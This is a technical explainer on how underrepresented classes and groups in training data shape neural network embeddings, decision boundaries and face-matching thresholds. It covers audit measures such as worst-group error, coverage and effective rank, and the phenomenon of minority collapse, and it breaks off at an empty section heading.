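# How underrepresentation in training data shapes learned embeddings and decision boundaries

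## Embeddings, decision boundaries and the two kinds of imbalance

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, chest X-rays or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they tend to do worse on kinds of input that are rare among those examples. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, where pregnant people might make up 5% of the population. Even a random sample would contain few pregnant patients for a model to learn from, so its predictions for them are likely to be less robust. In a neural network, underrepresentation can harm both the internal representation that the network computes for each input and the rule that turns this representation into a decision.

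### From an input to a decision

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The list that reaches the last layer is the embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) uses an image network whose embeddings have 512 dimensions and a text model whose embeddings have 768. If training has gone well, inputs of the same class have embeddings near one another.

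The last layer is the linear head. For each class *k* it holds a weight vector $w_k$, as long as the embedding, and a single number $b_k$, the intercept. From an embedding $x$ it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

The dot product $w_k \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. (*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) subtracts the intercept instead of adding it, which only changes the intercept's sign.) Practitioners often freeze all the earlier layers of an existing network and retrain only this head on their own data, so the head is worth studying separately.

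With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. Subtracting the class 0 logit from the class 1 logit gives a score $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the difference of the two weight vectors and $b$ the difference of the intercepts. The classifier predicts class 1 when $z$ is positive and class 0 when it is negative. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that this score is also the logarithm of the predicted odds. A score of 2 therefore means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of class 1, or a probability of 88%.

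The decision boundary is the set of points where $z = 0$. It is a line when the embedding has two dimensions, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Any two points on the boundary satisfy $w \cdot x = -b$, so the vector between them has a dot product of zero with $w$, which means that $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. The weight vector therefore sets the boundary's orientation, and changing the intercept moves the boundary without rotating it. The boundary lies at a distance of $|b| / \|w\|$ from the origin, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. With $w$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $b$ = −10, that distance is 2. Changing $b$ to −5 reduces it to 1.

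With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own boundary where their two logits are equal. *Linear Classification Loss Visualization*, an interactive demonstration from Stanford's CS231n course, draws a line for each class where that class's score is zero, and colours the background by the class with the highest score. The decision boundaries are the edges between the colours, not the lines.

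The margin of a training point is its distance from the boundary, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, and the margin of a classifier is the smallest margin of any training point. Lyu and colleagues give the distance a minus sign when the point lies on the wrong side, so a classifier with a positive margin has made no training errors. It can still make errors on new data. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions and 15% of them in the rarer class, the head separated the training data perfectly, but the two classes overlapped on new data and accuracy fell more for the rarer class.

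### Face matchers have a threshold instead

A face matcher has to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Most of the people at a border gate or a phone's lock screen never appeared in its training data, so a head with one weight vector per person would be useless. The matcher computes an embedding for each photograph and compares the two by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

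$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The matcher accepts a pair if its similarity reaches a fixed threshold, which is the matcher's entire decision boundary. For example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts any face whose embedding is within 60 degrees of the stored one, regardless of whose face is stored.

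*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses the usual definitions of the two possible errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that fall below it. The ISO/IEC 19795-10 standard recommends applying one threshold to everyone and computing both rates for each demographic group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) does this, and warns that tuning a separate threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

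A single threshold works equally well for everyone only if pairs of faces with the same similarity are equally likely to be true matches everywhere in the embedding. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, argue that this likelihood can vary with where the pairs lie. They attribute the variation to underrepresented groups occupying "lower-density regions" of the embedding, a common claim on which measurements disagree. Either way, the matcher has no class intercepts that imbalance could shift, so skewed training data can affect its decisions only through the embedding, and skewed validation data only through the choice of threshold.

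Face verification systems must meet false match rates so low that the errors are hard to count. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, cites a required rate of at most 0.01%. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, has 3,000 pairs of different people, so at that rate one would expect 0.3 false matches in the whole set and fewer within any one group.

### A rare class and a rare group

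Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 chest scans, of which 100 show a rare disease. The label to be predicted is itself rare, and this is class imbalance. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is 9,900 to 100, or 99. Now suppose that a second hospital collects 5,000 scans of sick patients and 5,000 of healthy ones, but that only 200 of these patients come from a particular background, 100 among the sick and 100 among the healthy. The classes are in perfect balance. The backgrounds have an imbalance ratio of 9,800 to 200, or 49, and this is group imbalance. (Some authors use the term differently. For Lyu and colleagues the "imbalance ratio" is the minority's share of the data, so their 0.02 corresponds to 49 here.)

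Counting the labels is enough to detect the first problem, but detecting the second requires a record of each patient's background. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) points out that this record may not exist.

The two kinds of imbalance also affect the boundary differently. The effect of a rare class follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the log-odds that a patient is sick as the sum of two terms. One compares how well the embedding fits the sick and the healthy. The other, $\ln(P(\text{sick})/P(\text{healthy}))$, depends only on how common the disease is, so it is the same for every patient and belongs in the intercept. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* shows that when the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the weight vector does not depend on the class frequencies. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the intercept changes by $\ln 10$, about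 2.3, and the boundary moves towards the rare class without rotating. *On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (2017) proves a similar result for a special case of logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such a head. In that case, multiplying the counts of one class by a whole number changes only the fitted intercept.

An example shows how such a shift affects each class's errors. Suppose two classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 units apart. With equal frequencies, the boundary sits halfway between the centres and misclassifies 2.3% of each class. At ten to one, it moves 0.58 units towards the rare class's centre. The rare class's error rises to 7.7%, the common class's falls to 0.5%, and the overall error drops from 2.3% to 1.2%. The rare class's higher error is not a training failure, because this boundary minimises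 the total number of errors.

All this assumes a fixed embedding. When the network learns the embedding and the head together, class sizes also affect the weight vectors. Li and colleagues summarise theoretical work in which the angles between these vectors depend on how many examples each class has.

When a group is rare within every class, the imbalance does not have such a simple effect on the intercept. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides the training data into four cells, the positives and negatives of a large group A and of a small group B, and fits one rule to all four. Because group B is small, the boundary depends mainly on group A's two cells and can pass through group B's positives.

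In a toy two-dimensional embedding, the healthy patients of both groups centre on (0, 0). Sick patients from the common group centre on (2, 0), but those from the rare group, in whom the disease looks different, centre on (0, 2). If the rare group supplies 2% of the sick patients, the average sick patient sits at (1.96, 0.04). The head then gives the second coordinate almost no weight, and the boundary runs close to the line where the first coordinate is 1. The typical sick patient from the rare group therefore falls on the healthy side. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such patients would also flag most of the healthy ones, because they too have a first coordinate near 0. The rare group needs a boundary at a different angle, such as the line where the two coordinates add up to 1, which also suits the common group.

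Ma and colleagues show that the problem persists in large samples because it comes from the groups' proportions, so more data drawn in the same proportions would not help. They hold each group's distribution fixed and vary only its share of the data. Under their conditions, the gap between the two groups' true positive rates (the share of sick patients that the classifier detects) grows at least in proportion to the amount by which the larger group's share exceeds one half. One condition is that, near the boundary, patients from the two groups with the same embedding must differ in how likely they are to be sick. If the same embedding meant the same risk for both groups, the mix would not affect the ideal boundary, and underrepresentation could do harm only through a poor embedding or noise from too few examples.

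Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In one experiment, they rebalanced the training of the head and of the embedding separately. On datasets where class imbalance dominated, rebalancing the head raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 11.9 points, while rebalancing the embedding did not help. On datasets where group imbalance (which they call attribute imbalance) dominated, only rebalancing the embedding helped, by 1.1 points. These results may somewhat overstate the contrast. Where group labels were missing, the rebalancing equalised the classes, which does not change how rare a group is if it is equally rare in every class.

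Real datasets rarely have only one kind of imbalance. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs often used to predict hair colour, blond men make up 1% of the pictures, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Men make up 42% of the pictures and blond people 15%, so the combination is much rarer than either trait. Counting each combination of label and sex as a group, Yang and colleagues list 71,629 training pictures in the largest group and 1,387 in the smallest, a ratio of about 52. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found class and group imbalance together in CelebA and three other standard benchmarks. A method that does well on such benchmarks may therefore have corrected only the class imbalance.

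### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

On a test set of 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, a classifier that gets every common case right and every rare case wrong is 95% accurate, so overall accuracy can hide complete failure on the rare cases. The usual training objective also averages over examples, so it gives more weight to classes with more of them, as *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) notes.

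Balanced error is the usual remedy for rare classes. It is the error rate of each class, averaged with every class counting equally:

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{error rate of class } k$$

If the 50 rare cases are a class of their own, the balanced error is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%, which is no better than always guessing the common class. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that balanced error equals the ordinary error on a test set where all classes are equally common.

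Now suppose the 50 are patients of a rare background, 25 among 500 sick people and 25 among 500 healthy ones, and the classifier again gets all of them wrong. Each class has an error rate of 5%, so the balanced error is also 5% and doesn't reveal the failure. Worst-group error, the highest error rate of any group, is 100%. An audit for group imbalance needs to measure worst-group error on data that the network has not seen. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that large networks can fit their training data perfectly, rare groups included, and still fail on new members of those groups. Training directly for the worst group therefore achieved little on its own. Combining it with limits on how closely the networks fit the training data raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three tasks.

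Worst-group error also has weaknesses. It covers only the groups that someone has defined, and Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) stress in *The Gold in Bias* that the choice of groups determines which differences become visible. In a group of 50, one mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points. Yang and colleagues found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medicine, lower precision can mean more false alarms.

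A high worst-group error shows that a classifier fails a group, but not why. To find the cause, an audit has to examine the embedding, the decision boundary and the classifier's scores. In the embedding, it has to measure coverage (how many training points lie near the group), scatter (how far the group's unseen examples fall from its centre) and crowding (how close together the embedding places things that should be told apart). If the embedding maps the group's sick and healthy members to the same point, no head can separate them. The boundary may be too close to the group, which a new intercept can correct, or at the wrong angle, which requires new weights. Finally, the audit has to check whether the scores are calibrated for the group, so that, for example, about 80% of the members given an 80% chance of disease are sick.

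## Identifying the rare groups and measuring where they lie

An audit starts by measuring each group's share of the training data and its absolute number of examples. Shahbazi and colleagues compare the two measures on a dataset of 1,000 people with fewer women than men. The dataset needs 445 women if the smaller group must be at least 80% of the size of the larger one, but only 100 if each group must have at least 100 members. Ma and colleagues showed that a group's share affects how strongly a shared boundary favours the common group. The absolute number limits what the model can learn about a group and how precisely anyone can measure the model's errors on that group.

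A common rule of thumb is to have 20 to 50 examples of each minority group. That is enough for little more than a rough average. An error rate of 10% measured on 30 people has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The rule is also of little use for estimating how many examples a neural network needs.

Missing data do the most harm near the decision boundary. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers labeled points as inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the classifiers drew the boundary straight across the gap. They missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with less than 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%.

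### Combinations of attributes

Groups defined by a single attribute can all be large while some of their combinations are tiny, as with blond men in CelebA. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that *n* yes-or-no attributes produce $2^n$ combinations, and that a European audit might have to cover several thousand groups. With ten such attributes, a dataset of 10,000 examples has about ten per group on average.

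Error rates for groups this small mean little on their own, and the bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around them, also fails. It resamples the data many times and records how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes it as unreliable for extremely small samples. For example, if a classifier is right about all five members of a group, every resample also contains no errors, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yet a classifier with a true error rate of 45% would get all five right about one time in twenty.

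A search for combinations of attributes with too few examples doesn't have to check every combination. If a dataset has fewer than 30 Asian women, it also has fewer than 30 unmarried Asian women. The algorithms that Shahbazi and colleagues review therefore report only the most general combinations that fall below the threshold, and skip the narrower combinations within them. Someone still has to remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men.

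A class and a visual feature can also rarely appear together even when both are common. In *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) computed the share of each class's training images that show each feature. This share was below 5% for 27% of the class-feature pairs in CelebA, 34% in a set of skin lesion images and 67% in a set of bird photographs. More than half of the bird pairs had no examples, though many of those gaps presumably reflect biology rather than poor sampling.

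### Searching without group labels

All of these counts require someone to have recorded the attributes. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, look for rare, badly served groups in tables that have no group labels. They project the data onto a direction, which reduces each example to a single number, and compute how skewed the numbers are:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{3\,(\text{mean} - \text{median})}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

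A small group far to one side pulls the mean towards it but hardly moves the median. Suppose 95% of the examples are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% around 10 with the same standard deviation. The mean is 0.5, the median about 0.07 and Pearson's median skewness about 0.54. If the two groups were equally large, the skewness would be 0.

The method looks for the most skewed directions and takes the examples at the far end of each, called the tail. If the classifier's loss is clearly higher in the tail than overall, a person examines the misclassified examples there and decides whether they form a meaningful group. With two columns, an exact search is fast because the median example changes at only a limited number of angles as the direction rotates. Search time rises steeply with the number of columns, so for wider tables Dehghankar and Asudeh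 try only directions that run from ordinary examples to those with the highest loss.

Dehghankar and Asudeh ran the exact search on the latitude and longitude of 1,000 sampled Chicago crime reports, then examined the tails of the resulting directions in the full set of more than 1.4 million. The most skewed directions ended in the city's largely white north side. A network that predicted whether a report led to an arrest was 87% accurate overall, and just as accurate in the most extreme 0.01% of reports along the top direction. But its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of arrests found, fell from 0.72 overall to 0.30 in that tail. They attribute the drop to class imbalance in the tail, so the rare group the search found also had a rare class.

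A test on 400 college applicants is less convincing. The 40 applicants in the tail included 2 women per man, compared with 1.1 in the whole dataset, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. But the 80 most extreme applicants included only 0.8 women per man, so the result may be due to chance. On tables with more columns and a hidden group label, three of five directions pointed to women in census data, and two of five pointed to white defendants in criminal records. In hospital data, women were such a small share of the tail that a person looking at it would probably not have recognised the group.

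K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, did worse. It split the applicants into clusters of 45 to 108 people, most with a sex ratio close to that of the whole dataset. A small group has too few members to get its own centre.

The skewness search works only if a linear boundary can roughly separate the rare group from everyone else. In a synthetic test with 20 dimensions, it found the rare group when a linear classifier could separate the groups with more than 80% accuracy, and missed it when they overlapped. The same search could run on an embedding, which is also a table of numbers, but with hundreds of dimensions there are far more directions to try, and some will look skewed by chance.

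Low-density regions of an embedding can contain bad data as well as rare groups. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) maps skin images from 29 datasets in one embedding. The low-density regions held non-clinical pictures, reconstruction errors and heavily obscured skin. Images of unusual body sites on people from underrepresented groups also formed "dark corners" of the embedding. Someone has to look at the images to tell the bad data from the underrepresented patients.

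### What "sparse" can mean

Once the groups are known, the audit can measure where they lie in the embedding. "Sparse" may mean that a rare group's region has low coverage, that the group's new examples scatter widely, or that its members are far apart.

Measures of coverage, scatter, crowding and density can disagree. Suppose a face matcher is trained on 100,000 people, only 100 of whom belong to group B. The group's coverage is likely to be low because so few training points come from it. But if the network has not learned the features that distinguish members of group B from one another, it may place them all in a narrow cone. The group would then have little scatter and severe crowding, and the estimated density of its region would be high.

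Whether a wide spread is good or bad also depends on the kind of group. Embeddings of one disease or one person should lie close together, but embeddings of different people should lie apart so that the matcher can distinguish them. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, suggest that a wider spread within a racial group goes with higher accuracy. Ahammed and colleagues instead interpret a wider spread among rare class–feature pairs as a sign of noisy embeddings. In CelebA, the average spread was 7.12 for the rarest quarter of pairs and 6.45 for the most common quarter. For birds, the figures were 10.60 and 8.77. The skin lesions showed no consistent pattern.

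### Formulas for coverage, scatter and crowding

**Coverage.** Let $r_k(x)$ be the distance from a new example $x$ to its *k*-th nearest training point $y$. This is usually the cosine distance $1 - s(x, y)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity from the previous section. A larger $r_k(x)$ means lower coverage. Auditors can average $r_k(x)$ over a group's new examples, or fix a radius and report the share of those examples with at least *k* training points within that radius.

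*Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) tests whether a small artificial dataset can stand in for a large real one. It adapts the radius to each point, counting a real test point as covered if an artificial point lies closer to it than its *k*th-nearest real neighbour, with *k* = 5. *WiCompass* (2026), a study of datasets for estimating body poses from radar signals, computes coverage over a range of *k* values because any single choice is somewhat arbitrary.

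**Scatter.** For *m* new examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of a group with average embedding $c$, Gwilliam and colleagues use the mean cosine distance to the centre:

$$\text{scatter} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - s(x_i, c)\bigr)$$

**Crowding.** For different people within a group, the natural measure is the mean similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

Here each $x_i$ should stand for a different person. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) first averages all of a person's photographs into one embedding. Otherwise, near-identical frames from a single video would make any group look dense.

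For two classes *a* and *b*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, use the mean cosine distance over all pairs with one example from each:

$$D(a, b) = \frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b}\bigl(1 - s(x_{a,i}, x_{b,j})\bigr)$$

This number alone doesn't reveal whether rarity brought the classes together, because automobiles and trucks look alike in any dataset. Maity and colleagues therefore train one model with class *a* cut to 1% of its examples and another on balanced data, and divide:

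$$\text{ratio} = \frac{D(a, b)\ \text{in the model trained with } a \text{ rare}}{D(a, b)\ \text{in the model trained on balanced data}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the classes are closer together when *a* is rare, and for automobiles and trucks it was 0.78. When no balanced dataset exists, as with their online biographies, they make the comparison within one model. For female surgeons, they divide the distance to female dentists by the distance to male surgeons. A result below 1 means the embedding places these women closer to women in another occupation than to men in their own.

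**Concentration.** The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the equivalent of a bell curve for points on a sphere. At a point $z$ its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu \cdot z}$, where $\mu$ is the central direction and $\kappa$ the concentration. At $\kappa = 0$ the points spread evenly over the sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ packs them more tightly. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $R$ be the length of their average. Bultygov and colleagues estimate the concentration in *d* dimensions as

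$$\kappa = \frac{R\,(d - R^2)}{1 - R^2}$$

With $R = 0.5$, this gives 341 for 512 dimensions and 85 for 128, so values from embeddings of different sizes are not comparable.

For embeddings of length 1, scatter, mean similarity and concentration are closely related:

$$\text{scatter} = 1 - R, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\bar{s}$$

If two of these measures give conflicting results for the same embedding, researchers most likely applied them to different points. Several photographs of one person show how widely that person's embeddings scatter, while one embedding from each of many people shows how crowded those people are. Bultygov and colleagues measured both and found that the concentration within each person hardly differed between racial groups, but the concentration between people did.

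A weakness of $D$ is that it also depends on how widely each class scatters. By the same relations, it equals $1 - R_a R_b \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the centres of the two classes. Suppose that both classes have $R = 0.9$ and that their centres are 60 degrees apart, which gives a distance of 0.595. If rarity moves the centres to 45 degrees apart but also widens the rare class's scatter, so that its $R$ falls to 0.64, the distance is 0.593. The ratio is almost exactly 1, even though the centres are much closer. An audit should therefore report $\theta$ as well.

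**Effective rank.** This measures in how many directions a group's embeddings vary. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the group's covariance matrix are its variances along perpendicular directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, study a common version called the participation ratio:

$$\text{effective rank} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

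Five equal variances give 5, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A low value for a group of many people suggests that the network has few directions for telling them apart.

### Why small groups look sparse

The most important trap affects the distance to the nearest neighbours. Suppose that the *n* training points of a group have density $p(x)$ around a point $x$, and that the embedding varies locally in *d* directions. A small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ then contains about $n\,p(x)\,V_d\,r^d$ of them, where $V_d$ is a constant. Setting this number equal to *k* and solving for the radius gives

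$$r_k(x) \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,p(x)\,V_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

The distance is therefore proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. If two groups have identical distributions but one has 10,000 points and the other has 100, neighbours in the smaller group are $100^{1/10} \approx 1.58$ times as far away in 10 dimensions. They would be 10 times as far away in two dimensions, but only 1.10 times as far in 50.

The 58% difference reflects a real lack of coverage, since a new member of the small group has fewer similar examples nearby. But it is not evidence that the network spreads the group out more, because the two distributions are the same by construction. If an audit had measured a ratio of 1.3 instead, the small group would look 30% sparser even though its distribution was about seven times as dense ($(1.58/1.3)^{10} \approx 7$).

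Here *d* is usually much smaller than the number of entries in the embedding. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) estimates *d* for face embeddings with 128 and 512 entries. Effective rank is not a substitute for *d* because it describes the overall shape of the set of points. For example, points on a circle have an effective rank of 2 but vary locally in only one direction.

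With equal-sized subsamples, the auditor doesn't need to know *d*. The auditor draws 100 points at random from the larger group, measures the distances, repeats this many times and compares the range of results with the small group's result. Subsampling also helps with other measures, some of which err in the opposite direction. If embeddings are at right angles to one another, $\bar{s}$ is 0 and $R$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$. Ten such points have a scatter of 0.68 and a thousand have 0.97, so the small group looks tighter. The pairwise mean $\bar{s}$ does not have this bias. Effective rank also comes out too low. Chun and colleagues show that, when all of the embedding's coordinates are available, the measured reciprocal of effective rank is too high by roughly one over the number of examples. A group with a true effective rank of 50 measures about 49.5 with 5,000 examples but only 25 with 50. They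 also derive an estimator that removes most of this bias.

Searching for neighbours across all groups requires a balanced reference set, with equal numbers of points from each group. Gwilliam and colleagues drew 5,000 test images from each of four racial groups and classified each image's group by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours. Bultygov and colleagues used a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They adjust similarity scores by local density, and balancing the reference set accounted for most of the reduction in false match rate gaps.

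They also had to choose the number of neighbours carefully. Different people's embeddings are almost at right angles to each other, so with 128 neighbours $R$ was close to $1/\sqrt{128} = 0.088$ for everybody, which corresponds to a concentration of about 46. To make the differences visible, they subtracted 60 degrees from every angle before computing the similarities, setting angles below 60 degrees to zero.

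### Plots, training points and guessed labels

Many papers show embeddings as two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together. t-SNE sets a separate distance scale for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. This removes much of the difference in density that an audit is meant to measure.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that two well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot may come from data with hardly any separation. t-SNE weights each neighbour by $e^{-(\text{distance})^2/2\sigma^2}$ and divides by the sum of these weights. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the plot stays the same even when the constant is large enough to make all points almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues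 also prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. A plot can suggest which examples to inspect, but the measurements have to be made in the full embedding.

Measuring scatter and crowding also requires examples that the network has not seen. Training fits the embedding to the training examples, so a rare group's training points can form a tight cluster while new members of the group fall elsewhere. Maity and colleagues trained on 75% of their biographies and computed every measure on the rest. Measuring coverage requires both training and new examples, because it uses the distances from new examples to training points.

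Finally, someone has to assign the group labels. In the face dataset that Gwilliam and colleagues used, every image has one of four racial labels, which sometimes doesn't match how the person identifies. Bultygov and colleagues balanced their reference set using labels from automatic race and gender classifiers, and they acknowledge that classifier errors could upset the balance.

Such errors are especially damaging for rare groups. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 people belong to a group, and that a classifier labels 95% of members and 95% of non-members correctly. It finds 1,900 members but also labels 4,900 non-members as members, so only 28% of the people it labels as members belong to the group. Any difference between members and non-members will therefore look much smaller than it is. If the classifier works from the same embedding, it is also likely to miss the members farthest from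 the group's centre, which makes the group look less scattered. Checking a random sample of the labels by hand gives an estimate of how many are wrong.

| Measure | Question it answers | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Count and share | How much training data does the group have? | Checking attributes one at a time and missing rare combinations |
| Distance to the *k*-th nearest training point | Are there similar training examples nearby? | Comparing groups of different sizes and blaming the network |
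| Mean cosine distance to the centre | How widely do new examples scatter? | Measuring on training examples |
| Mean similarity between people, or distance between classes | How crowded is the group? | Counting several photographs of one person as different people |
| Distance with a rare class divided by distance with balanced data | Are two classes closer when one is rare? | Overlooking wider scatter, which can hide the change |
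| Concentration $\kappa$ | How tightly do points cluster around a direction? | Comparing embeddings with different numbers of dimensions |
| Effective rank | In how many directions do members vary? | Estimating it from a few dozen examples without a correction |

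## Checking what supervised training did to rare classes

Supervised training on imbalanced data can make the head's weight vectors for rare classes shorter and more similar in direction. It can also produce an embedding that separates the rare training examples perfectly but misplaces new ones. Both problems raise the error rate on rare classes, but they have to be measured differently.

### How each example moves the weight vectors

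A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an example of class $y$, the usual training loss is $-\ln p_y$, known as the softmax or cross-entropy loss. Differentiating it gives the change that one example with embedding $x$ makes to the weight vector $w_k$, for a step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta w_k = \begin{cases} +\eta\,(1 - p_k)\,x & \text{if the example belongs to class } k \\ -\eta\,p_k\,x & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

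Each example therefore pulls the weight vector of its own class towards its embedding and pushes all the others away.

Suppose five classes have 5,000 images each and five have 50. In one pass through the data, a rare class gets 50 pulls and 25,200 pushes, while a common class gets 5,000 pulls and 20,250 pushes. At the start of training, every probability is about 0.1, so each pull has strength 0.9 and each push has strength 0.1. The pulls on a rare class therefore total 45 and the pushes total 2,520. For a common class, the totals are 4,500 and 2,025. This mismatch shrinks as the network learns to give rare classes low probabilities, which weakens the pushes. If the head has intercepts, training settles where the pulls and pushes on each class have equal total strength.

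A more lasting problem is that any two rare classes get almost the same pushes. Of the 25,200 images that push on each class's weight vector, 25,150 push on both. Only the 100 images in the two classes act differently on the two vectors, compared with 10,000 for a pair of common classes, so little in the data keeps the rare vectors apart.

Li and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which some classes have a weight vector but no examples. They removed every example from 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and trained a small vision transformer on the rest. The empty classes' weight vectors started almost at right angles to one another. After 50 passes through the data, their average cosine similarity was above 0.99, because they had received identical pushes and no pulls. The vectors merged less completely in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained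 with the softmax loss on the ten-class CIFAR-10. With three to seven classes empty, their average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.84 after 1,000 passes.

### Neural collapse on balanced data

To judge whether rare classes' weight vectors are too close together, we need to know where they would lie if the classes were equally common. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described the arrangement, which they called neural collapse, that networks approach when training on balanced data continues long after they classify every training example correctly. The training embeddings of each class converge to the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. Each weight vector points in the direction of its class mean, and the head in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding.

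The angle between any two classes is the largest that $K$ directions can all have with one another:

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If $K$ vectors of length 1 have the same angle $\theta$ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)\cos\theta$. This cannot be negative, so the largest possible $\theta$ is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

### Minority collapse

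To explain this pattern, Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, replaced the network with a much simpler problem. Their layer-peeled model keeps the head and discards every earlier layer. Each training embedding becomes a free variable that the optimiser can place anywhere:

$$\min_{w,\,x}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W, \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\|x_i\|^2 \le E_H$$

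Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $n_k$ the number in class $k$. The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ stand in for weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of a network's weights. Without them, making every vector longer could always reduce the loss further. The model contains no images, so it can describe where a flexible network would put its training examples but not where new examples will fall.

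Fang and colleagues proved that with balanced classes, every optimal solution shows neural collapse. They then solved the model numerically for a mix of large and small classes. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angle between the small classes' weight vectors shrank, reaching zero at a finite threshold. In this state, called minority collapse, the head gives all the rare classes the same probability whatever the input, so it can't distinguish between them. Tighter limits and fewer rare classes both lower the threshold. They found the finite threshold numerically and proved only that the vectors merge as the ratio goes to infinity.

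Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, which has ten types of clothing. They kept all the images in three, five or seven of the ten classes, cut the other classes to a small fraction, and trained for 350 passes. The rare classes' weight vectors merged, as predicted. For VGG-13, an older image network, the layer-peeled model closely predicted the ratio at which this happened. In ResNet-18, the vectors merged only at much higher ratios. With seven common classes, they merged at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left one and two images per rare class, respectively.

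They also kept each rare class at five or six images and made each common class 1,000 times larger. Test accuracy on the rare classes was lower than when every class had five or six images. In one FashionMNIST run, ResNet-18 classified 5.5% of the rare test images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing.

### The exact threshold

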